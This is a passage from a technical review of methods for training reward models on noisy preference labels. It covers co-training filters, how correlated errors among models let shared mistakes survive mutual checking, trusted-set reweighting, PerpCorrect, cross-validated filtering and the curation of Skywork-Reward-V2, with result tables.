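| HH-RLHF, 40% flipped | Ordinary | 81.43 | 44.08 | 71.19 | 72.49 | 64.42 |
| HH-RLHF, 40% flipped | CRM | 85.20 | 34.92 | 68.87 | 86.15 | 74.36 |
| UltraFeedback, 20% flipped | Ordinary | 86.03 | 54.82 | 76.52 | 71.94 | 70.19 |
| UltraFeedback, 20% flipped | CRM | 91.32 | 53.12 | 57.25 | 83.51 | 73.98 |

With HH-RLHF, CRM gained almost 14 points on reasoning but lost 9 on hard chat, where it did much worse than guessing. With UltraFeedback, it lost 19 points on safety. If all four categories counted equally, the 9.94-point gain on HH-RLHF would shrink to 1.5 points, and the gain on UltraFeedback would become a 1-point loss. This is the pattern to expect from a filter that improves the data on average but removes useful labels of one kind. The losses may have another cause, however, because the scores don't show which labels CRM removed.

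### What happened when the model reviewed itself

Zhang and colleagues also tested a single reward model that filtered each batch by its own loss. This is the most direct test of confirmation bias in reward modelling so far, because it compares a model's own selections with a peer's. The figures are overall RewardBench accuracy after training on HH-RLHF.

| Version | 0% flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
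|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.53 | 65.78 | 64.42 |
| Self-review | 71.24 | 70.39 | 67.56 |
| Easy-to-hard schedule, no filter | 73.72 | 72.62 | 71.50 |
| Peer review, no schedule | 75.06 | 74.11 | 72.25 |
| Full CRM | 77.63 | 76.19 | 74.36 |

Self-review did worse than peer review at every noise level, as the confirmation-bias account predicts. How much worse depends on whether the self-review version also used the easy-to-hard schedule, which the paper leaves unclear. If it did, adding the self-filter lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points compared with the schedule alone. If it didn't, the fair comparison is with peer review alone, which was 4 to 5 points better.

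On the second reading, self-filtering still beat ordinary training by 3 to 5 points, but that gain is doubtful. The ordinary model's reported overall scores at 20% and 40% are more than 4 points lower than the weighted averages of its category scores, using weights that fit most of the paper's other totals. Correcting the overall scores would remove nearly all of the gain at 20% and reverse it at 40%.

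The peer's advantage could also have a cause other than confirmation bias. A model learns little from pairs it already fits, and a peer's selections include some that the first model hasn't fitted yet. Training on those pairs would help even if neither model had a mistake to entrench. Like the RIME and PLC-DPO ablations, the test compares final accuracy and doesn't follow a known mistake through training.

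Simply having two models explains little of the improvement. With no added flips, averaging two separately trained reward models scored 68.79, only about 2 points above one ordinary model, while the two CRM models scored 76.42 and 77.63.

The schedule accounted for much of the gain, adding about 7 points without dropping any labels. It may also keep the filter from removing many corrective labels. If the margin measures how strongly the model agrees with the label, as it does in CRM's DPO version, pairs whose labels contradict the model come last and are batched together. Since the filter drops a fixed share of every batch, most of those labels survive, whether they are corrections or errors.

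Zhang and colleagues argue that the schedule keeps the two models equally competent, so that a weaker one doesn't pass its errors to the other. Yu and colleagues wanted their networks to stay different from each other. These aims are compatible, since equally good models can make different mistakes, but a shared schedule could also make the mistakes more alike. The two Llama models already had the same pretrained weights and labels, and presumably differed at first only in the small, randomly initialised layer that produces the score.

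Pairing models from different families is an obvious way to make them less alike. The next table gives RewardBench accuracy for several pairings.

| Pairing | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 3B with Llama 3B | 77.63 |
| Qwen 3B with Qwen 3B | 77.22 |
| Llama 3B with Qwen 3B | 78.76 |
| Llama 8B with Llama 8B | 81.23 |
| Qwen 7B with Qwen 7B | 86.17 |
| Llama 8B with Qwen 7B | 85.12 |

Mixing model families helped the small models by about 1 point. Among the larger models, a pair of Qwens did better than a Qwen paired with a Llama. The quality of the models mattered more than whether they came from different families.

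### Ten votes from the same data

Before CRM, Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same preference pairs, in different random orders, and used them to check the labels in HH-RLHF. For each label, they averaged the ten models' score gaps in its favour, then flipped the 20% of labels with the lowest averages.

Support predicted well whether GPT-4 agreed with the label. Agreement rose from 16.4% for the least-supported validation pairs to 54.4% for pairs with support near zero and 95.6% for the 500 pairs with the most support. Support also predicted which labels were useful for training. Two reward models, one trained only on the least-supported tenth of the data and the other only on the next tenth, both did worse than guessing on validation pairs.

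For one pair, about how to study for a test, the average gap was −5.86 with a standard deviation of 0.75. The spread is so small that all ten models must have disagreed with the label. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because reshuffling the data only averages out mistakes that depend on the order of training. If the labels favour long answers, all ten models can learn the same bias. If the models share a mistake on 5% of pairs, their vote will be wrong on at least 5% of pairs, however many models vote.

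Correlation limits the value of a panel in much the same way. If every two voters have a correlation of ρ, the average of n votes is as reliable as the average of

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding by Kohli (2026) that a panel of nine frontier language-model judges carried only about two votes' worth of independent information. By this formula, that implies a correlation of about 0.44. At that level, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.3 votes.

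### How correlated models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. It is the largest such measurement, covering more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, where each question had three wrong options, the models agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, where most questions had nine wrong options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13%.

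Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models also agreed more often on wrong answers, even when their companies and architectures differed. Replacing a weak peer with a stronger one may therefore reduce mistakes but make the models' remaining mistakes more alike.

These percentages don't carry over directly to reward models. A preference pair has only one wrong answer, so two models that are both wrong always agree, and the relevant measure is how often both are wrong. Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the key for grading others, which is closer to label filtering. The grader overrated models less accurate than itself, partly because it accepted wrong answers that it shared. It underrated more accurate models because it marked them wrong when they correctly answered questions it had got wrong. A reward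 model that filters another model's training labels makes the same error when it rejects corrective labels.

Gorbett and colleagues measured how often two models are both wrong. They had 15 open-weight models from five families judge whether claims from five datasets were true. They recorded each model's yes-or-no answers and trained probes, simple classifiers that predict whether a claim is true from a model's internal activations.

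After adjusting for the models' tendency to answer yes, two models both accepted 13.3% of the false claims. With one type of probe, the figure fell to 9.1%. The probes did better because they were more accurate. Their errors were no more independent, with a correlation of 0.28 compared with 0.25 for the models' answers. On average, a second probe caught only about two-fifths of the more accurate probe's mistakes.

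Choosing models from different families made surprisingly little difference to how often they shared errors. With the same type of probe, it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Part of the overlap in the formula comes from the error rates alone, and less accurate partners can cancel out the benefit of a lower correlation. Shared errors ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairings, so family is a poor guide to whether two particular models will check each other well.

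Giving the models separate training data didn't help much either. When Gorbett and colleagues trained the two probes on different halves of the data, the correlation fell by 0.043 for one type and didn't fall for the other. Separate data might help more if the labels contained scattered errors, since each model would memorize different ones. It would do little about a bias throughout the dataset, because both halves would contain it.

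Neither study measured pairs of reward models trained on the same noisy preferences. The errors of such a pair could be more correlated than those in the two studies, since both models would share the annotators' mistakes as well as whatever their pretraining has in common.

Some shared mistakes can be detected without knowing the correct answers. If two models both accept "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72", they share a mistake, because the claims can't both be true. But this check can't catch two models that consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one. A reward model that gives each response a single score is always consistent, because it can't rank A above B and B above A. Gorbett and colleagues prove that the frequency of these consistent shared mistakes can't be determined from the models' verdicts alone. The same verdicts could be correct or a shared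 mistake, depending on which claim is true.

The researchers did find ways to rank the accepted claims by how likely they were to be shared mistakes. A detector trained on known examples reached an AUROC of 0.82, which fell to about 0.65 on datasets it hadn't seen. Within a dataset, probes trained only to tell true claims from false ones reached 0.90. Both methods were trained on claims that the researchers already knew to be true or false.

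## Can trusted held-out labels break the loop?

Two models that share a mistake can fail to catch it when they check each other, but a label that neither model chose can still expose it. Such labels usually come from a *trusted set*, a small set of carefully checked labels kept apart from the noisy training data. Developers can use it during training to decide which noisy labels to learn from, or afterwards to check the labels a filter discarded.

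### Weighting noisy labels by whether they help

In *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018) point out that the small-loss rule contradicts methods for unbalanced data. The rule favours examples with a low loss, while those methods favour examples with a high loss because they probably belong to the neglected class. If a dataset is both noisy and unbalanced, you can't tell from the loss which examples to favour. Ren and colleagues argue that the problem is ill-defined without an unbiased set of examples as the target.

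Their method gives each training label a weight that depends on whether learning from it would reduce the loss on the trusted set. Each update has five steps:

1. Draw a batch of noisy training examples and a batch of trusted ones.
2. Give each training example a provisional weight εᵢ, starting at zero, and write down the model that one training step would produce: θ̂ = θ − α Σ εᵢ∇fᵢ(θ). Here θ is the current model, fᵢ is the loss on example i and α is the step size.
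3. Calculate how the average trusted loss of θ̂ would change if each εᵢ rose slightly.
4. Set the weight to zero for examples that would raise the trusted loss. Weight the others in proportion to how much they would lower it, and scale the weights to add up to 1.
5. Go back to θ and take a real training step with these weights.

If F is the average trusted loss, the weight before scaling is proportional to

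max(0, ∇fᵢ · ∇F)

so a label counts only if it pushes the model in a direction that the trusted labels also favour.

In the hundred-pair example, this reverses the small-loss rule's effect. Suppose the trusted set contains a few pairs of the same kind, and all the pairs, trusted and training, share one score gap. At q = 0.05, a trusted label pushes the gap towards the right answer with strength 0.95. A correct training label does the same, so its weight is proportional to 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.90. A wrong label pushes the other way and gets zero weight, so all the weight goes to the 80 correct labels.

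A biased trusted set gives a very different result. If every trusted label wrongly favours the long answer, only the 20 wrong training labels get any weight, as under the small-loss rule. If 60% of the trusted labels do, the model improves until q reaches 0.4 and stays there, so it still ranks the long answer higher. If the trusted set has no pairs of this kind, their weights in training depend on whatever they happen to share with the trusted pairs.

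The next table shows test accuracy in image classification with 40% of labels wrong. The trusted set had 1,000 images when the errors were spread across classes, and 10 images per class when every wrong label was the same class. "Random weights" means that examples were weighted at random, without using their labels or the trusted set.

| Method | CIFAR-10, spread | CIFAR-100, spread | CIFAR-10, one class | CIFAR-100, one class |
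|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.0 | 50.7 | 59.5 | 37.8 |
| Random weights | 86.1 | 58.0 | 69.5 | 36.6 |
| Ordinary training, then fine-tuning on the trusted set | 78.7 | 54.5 | 82.8 | 54.2 |
| Weights from the trusted set | 86.9 | 61.3 | 86.7 | 59.3 |

With scattered errors on CIFAR-10, random weights did almost as well as weights from the trusted set, so the trusted labels contributed little. They mattered much more when the errors were all in the same direction. Even then, fine-tuning on the trusted labels alone produced 23 of the 27 points gained on CIFAR-10.

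The trusted set could also be very small. On CIFAR-10 with one-class errors, using only 15 trusted images lowered accuracy by about 2 points, and using more than 100 brought no further gain. The method mainly needs more computing time, roughly three times as much as ordinary training.

### Learning how the labels go wrong

A trusted set can also show which mistakes annotators tend to make. Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (*Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, 2018) estimate a table of probabilities, Cᵢⱼ, that an example of true class i ends up with label j. They first train a network on the noisy labels to predict the label an annotator would give. They fill in the table by averaging this network's predictions over the trusted examples of each true class. They then train a second network to predict the true class. On noisy examples, they use the table to convert its predictions into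 predictions of the annotator's label before comparing them with the actual labels.

For preference pairs shown in random order, the table would normally reduce to a single error rate. The corrected loss is then the two-state loss with ε measured instead of assumed. Measuring this single rate doesn't help with a mistake confined to one kind of pair.

The method works much better if someone chooses the classes well. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, annotators wrongly preferred the longer answer in 200 of the 300 cases where it was worse, and made no other mistakes. Suppose the classes are "longer is better" and "shorter is better". The trusted pairs would show that annotators choose the shorter answer a third of the time when it is better and never when it is worse. If the model gives the shorter answer a probability t of being better, the predicted probability of a label favouring that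 answer is t/3. On the 300 pairs, a third of the labels favour the shorter answer, so t = 1 fits best. The model recovers the right ranking even though two-thirds of those labels are wrong. But it must be able to distinguish the 300 pairs from the other 700, and someone must already have suspected that length affected the labels.

An earlier method, from *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (2016), estimates the table without any true labels by treating the examples that the network most confidently assigns to a class as true members of that class. Hendrycks and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10, moving labels from each class to one other class and averaging the error over noise strengths from zero to 100%. The average error was 53.3% without correction, 38.6% with the earlier method and 6.6% with their own, which used trusted labels for 5% of the data. Ren and colleagues'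 method averaged 21.9%, and on CIFAR-100 it did worse than no correction, though a competing group ran these tests.

The gains were smaller in the test most like using a model judge, where the wrong labels came from a weak classifier. Correction cut the CIFAR-10 error only from 28.3% to 26.9% with 1% of the data trusted, and from 25.9% to 19.2% with 10% trusted.

### Fifty clean preference pairs

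In 2024, Kong, Xu and colleagues, in *Perplexity-aware Correction for Robust Alignment with Noisy Preferences*, applied trusted labels to preference data. Their method, PerpCorrect, uses perplexity, which measures how unexpected a language model finds a text:

1. Train a copy of the language model with DPO on a small set of clean pairs.
2. For each noisy pair, take the log perplexity of the labelled winner and subtract that of the loser. A high result makes the label suspect.
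3. Fit two bell curves to the results, one for clean labels and one for wrong ones.
4. Retrain the copy on the clean pairs, the labels that look most certainly right, and the labels that look most certainly wrong after flipping them. Repeat with a larger share of the data.
5. Flip every label on the suspect side of the point where the curves cross, and train the final model on the result.

Before the first step, the perplexity differences didn't separate right labels from wrong ones at all.

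With 40% of labels flipped at random in Golden HH, a version of the HH data, PerpCorrect raised a Llama model's reward accuracy from 53.15% to 94.92%, while Robust DPO reached 90.45%. At 10% noise, where ordinary DPO already scored 92.53%, PerpCorrect reached 97.51%. On OASST1, a harder dataset, PerpCorrect raised a smaller model's accuracy from 52.42% to 68.49% at 40% noise.

Kong and colleagues also varied the number of clean pairs, again with 40% noise on Golden HH.

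| Clean pairs | Reward accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10 | 81.40% |
| 20 | 88.26% |
| 30 | 94.21% |
| 50 | 95.43% |
| 200 | 96.04% |

About 50 clean pairs were therefore enough. But PerpCorrect uses these labels, which the model didn't choose, only at the start. In later rounds, the model filters the data itself and flips the labels it judges wrong, so the clean pairs help mainly by making the model accurate enough initially that its later corrections improve the labels overall.

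A small set of trusted labels is enough for random flips, because a general sense of which responses are better exposes these errors throughout the data. A mistake about a rare kind of pair is harder to catch. If that kind makes up 2% of the data, a random sample of 50 clean pairs has a 36% chance of including none of them.

### Judging only labels the model hasn't seen

A cheaper safeguard than collecting clean labels is to stop a model from judging labels it has trained on. Cross-validated filtering does this by splitting the data in half, training a model on each half, and having each model judge the labels in the other half. Gao and colleagues split their data the same way to measure difficulty.

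Hsu, Luo and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Medical Annotation Quality to Decrease Labeling Burden Using Stratified Noisy Cross-Validation*, applied this to 70,000 photographs of the retina. One grader had labeled each photograph for risk of glaucoma, an eye disease. They scored each label by whether the model trained on the other half of the data agreed with it about referring the patient, and by how confident the model was.

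Filtering by score alone risked discarding the rarer referral labels. About 25% of all labels were referrals, but none of the 1,000 highest-scoring labels were, and only 0.72% of the top 10,000 were. The models recognised about 90% of the healthy cases but under half of those needing referral. Hsu and colleagues therefore ranked the two groups separately and kept the same proportion of each. They warn that if graders flag a certain kind of image less than half the time, both models can learn to call it healthy, and a filter that ranks all labels together may then exclude every referral label for that kind of image.

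The filtering helped when labels were scarce. On three test sets, a model trained on the best 30,000 of 40,000 labels came within 2 points of one trained on all 70,000. Filtering the full dataset did not improve results.

Iterative label refinement splits the data, which doesn't remove a shared mistake, but it also adds information from outside the loop. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) uses the method to repair demonstrations, which are example answers for a model to imitate, rather than preference labels. Two models train on different halves of the demonstrations, and each writes new answers for the half it hasn't seen. A judge compares each new answer with the old one, and the new answers it prefers replace up to 15% of the dataset. The next model starts again from the original pretrained weights,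 so an error can carry over through the data but not through the model's weights.

In most of the experiments, the judge was a small language model that made many mistakes, but it had been trained on correct answers not given to the models under training. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 37.9% after four rounds of refinement, 34.1% after four rounds of DPO, and 33.9% with robust DPO. Ye and colleagues suggest that robust losses do poorly because the errors are systematic, though the faulty demonstrations may also contribute.

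Having each model write answers only for examples it hadn't seen wasn't enough without the judge. When Ye and colleagues kept this precaution but replaced the same share of answers without using the judge, performance fell on every task.

### Checking what the filter threw away

A developer can also test a filter directly by having people review the labels it dropped. In a similar test by Hsu and colleagues, a glaucoma specialist regraded the 1,277 images with the lowest-scoring labels, without seeing the old labels or knowing why those images were chosen.

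| Original label | Specialist agreed | Specialist disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Refer | 94 | 667 |
| Don't refer | 144 | 372 |

The specialist upheld 238 of the original decisions, or 19%. The model was usually right, but if a filter had dropped all these labels, 28% of the "don't refer" labels it dropped would have been correct, against 12% of the "refer" labels. The 19% probably understates the filter's error rate, because these were the labels that the models rejected most confidently, and labels nearer the cut-off are more likely to be correct. Specialists had also graded most of the training images, so the models may have learned specialists' grading habits.

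A random sample of the discarded labels avoids the first problem. Suppose a filter has dropped 2,000 of 10,000 labels, and careful annotators relabel a random 100 of them without seeing the original labels or the model's verdicts. If 60 of the original labels were correct, then an estimated 60% of all the discarded labels are correct. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 5 points, so the margin of error is about plus or minus 10 points.

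Whether 60% is bad depends on the noise rate. If 20% of all the labels were wrong, about 80% of the labels dropped by a random filter would be correct, so this filter is better than chance. It has removed about 800 wrong labels and 1,200 correct ones, leaving 8,000 labels with a noise rate of 15%. That improvement may not be worth losing the correct labels, particularly if they were mostly of one kind.

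The annotators should therefore sort the sample by kind of pair. In the earlier dataset with 100 misranked pairs and 900 others, the filter dropped 80 corrective labels and 120 wrong ones, so a sample of 100 discards would contain about 40 correct labels. Sorting would show that all 40 came from pairs where the short answer was right, and that none of the discards from those pairs were wrong. That pattern is strong evidence that the model is mistaken, and the overall figure of 40% could hide it. By checking a second sample, drawn from the labels the filter kept, the annotators would find the wrong labels that survived because they agreed with the model.

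An independent reward model could do this relabelling more cheaply, as in PLC-DPO's external check, but it would only correct the first model's mistakes where it doesn't share them.

Overall validation accuracy is a poor test for entrenched mistakes. If a filter completely reverses the model's ranking on 2% of cases, accuracy can fall by at most 2 points. With 500 validation pairs and accuracy around 75%, the standard error is also about 2 points, so a drop of that size could easily be chance. Overall accuracy can even rise, from 75% to 76.4%, if the filter lifts accuracy to 78% on the other 98% of cases while cutting it to zero on the 2%.

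Ten trusted pairs of the affected kind would be enough to reveal the problem, because a model that is right 75% of the time has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting all ten wrong. A random validation set would need about 500 pairs to include ten of that kind.

### When the model supplies the trusted labels

Each of these checks assumes that the trusted labels don't come from the model itself. Qu, Li and Yuan (2026) drop this assumption in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*. Their method, PACMR-DPO, weights noisy labels much as Ren and colleagues do, but replaces the trusted set with the model's confident predictions.

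A small network sets each pair's weight from the rewards that DPO implies for the two responses. After a trial update with those weights, the policy predicts the winners of some other training pairs without using their recorded labels. Predictions with a probability of at least 0.60 become the target labels. The method then translates each prompt, but not the responses, into Chinese and back, and measures how well the policy's predictions for the reworded prompts match the targets. It adjusts the weighting network to improve the match.

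This measures consistency, which a mistaken model can easily have. In the hundred-pair example, the model gives the long answer a preference probability of 0.95, so its mistake passes the threshold and becomes the target. If rewording the prompt doesn't change that preference, the method will favour the labels that strengthen the mistake. Qu and colleagues prove that learned weights can in principle recover what DPO would learn from clean data, but their proof uses clean labels where PACMR-DPO uses predictions.

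The method did well when labels were flipped at random. The table gives win rates in percent against ordinary DPO on TL;DR, a summarization dataset, and on HH-RLHF, as judged by GPT-5.1. Ties count as neither wins nor losses, so a method can beat DPO with a win rate below 50%. "Self-agreement" weights each label by the probability that the model gives it.

| Data and noise rate | Best existing robust DPO method | Self-agreement | Weights from a "clean" set | PACMR-DPO |
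|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, 20% | 55.4 | 55.0 | 52.8 | 61.6 |
| TL;DR, 30% | 60.9 | 61.5 | 61.9 | 61.1 |
| TL;DR, 40% | 52.4 | 49.4 | 62.6 | 61.1 |
| HH-RLHF, 20% | 60.5 | 62.6 | 58.9 | 65.1 |
| HH-RLHF, 30% | 60.6 | 63.9 | 73.4 | 74.0 |
| HH-RLHF, 40% | 41.4 | 37.5 | 39.0 | 40.6 |

PACMR-DPO beat the version with a "clean" set in four of the six settings, but language models, not people, had checked that set. Qu and colleagues took 256 pairs from TL;DR and 512 from HH-RLHF, and flipped a label only when three language models all judged it wrong. If all three wrongly rejected a correct label, the set would gain an error, and if even one accepted an annotator's error, that error would stay. The result therefore compares two kinds of model judgement, and doesn't show how a set checked by people would have done.

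Qu and colleagues also measured the accuracy of the predictions, using a policy trained on the original labels without the added noise. At the 0.60 threshold, its predictions matched the original labels 82.74% of the time on TL;DR and 75.58% on HH-RLHF. In practice, a policy trained on noisy labels supplies the targets, and its accuracy may be lower. They acknowledge that the test shows the effect of rewording prompts, not how noise degrades the model.

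The same figures show that the consistency test catches few errors. On HH-RLHF, 24.4% of the confident predictions contradicted the original labels, but only 2.8% changed direction when the prompt was reworded. Even if every prediction that changed had contradicted its label, almost nine in ten of the contradicting predictions would have passed the test. Some of the contradicting predictions were surely right, since HH-RLHF has many bad labels, but the consistency test can't identify which.

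### What people checked in Skywork-Reward-V2

Human checking is hard to scale, so large datasets combine a little of it with a lot of automatic labelling. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs and kept 26 million to train a series of reward models. The first stage built up about a million pairs over eight rounds. People verified only the "gold" labels, while language models supplied the "silver" labels that trained the reward model in this stage. The second stage covered tens of millions more pairs without human annotation.

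In the first stage, the method uses the gold labels to choose which version of the reward model to keep, to find where the model goes wrong, and as worked examples for the language models that label similar pairs. The second use reverses the small-loss rule by collecting more data similar to the gold labels the model finds unlikely, which is what a model with an early mistake needs. If the reward model gives a gold label a probability p of one half or less, the method finds the eight most similar unverified pairs and sends them for labelling. If p is above one half, it finds 8(1 − p) pairs, rounded up, which is three at p = 0.7 and one at p = 0.9.

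The annotators weren't entirely independent of the models, since they could consult language models as well as search engines. The rules forbade them to rely completely on a language model and left them responsible for the final decision. They had to run a search for factual questions.

One of the resulting models, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 79.3 across seven benchmarks. The best earlier open reward model in the comparison, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8. These scores reflect the dataset's size as well as its quality. Like validation accuracy, an average score can also hide a mistake about a rare kind of pair.

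In the second stage, Liu and colleagues keep a pair's existing label without checking it again if the best reward model from the first stage is confident enough in it, so a wrong label that matches the model's own mistake can survive. They also use a second reward model, trained only on the gold labels, to help select the data. This model can't have learned errors from the silver labels, but it may have learned little about kinds of pair that the annotators never checked.
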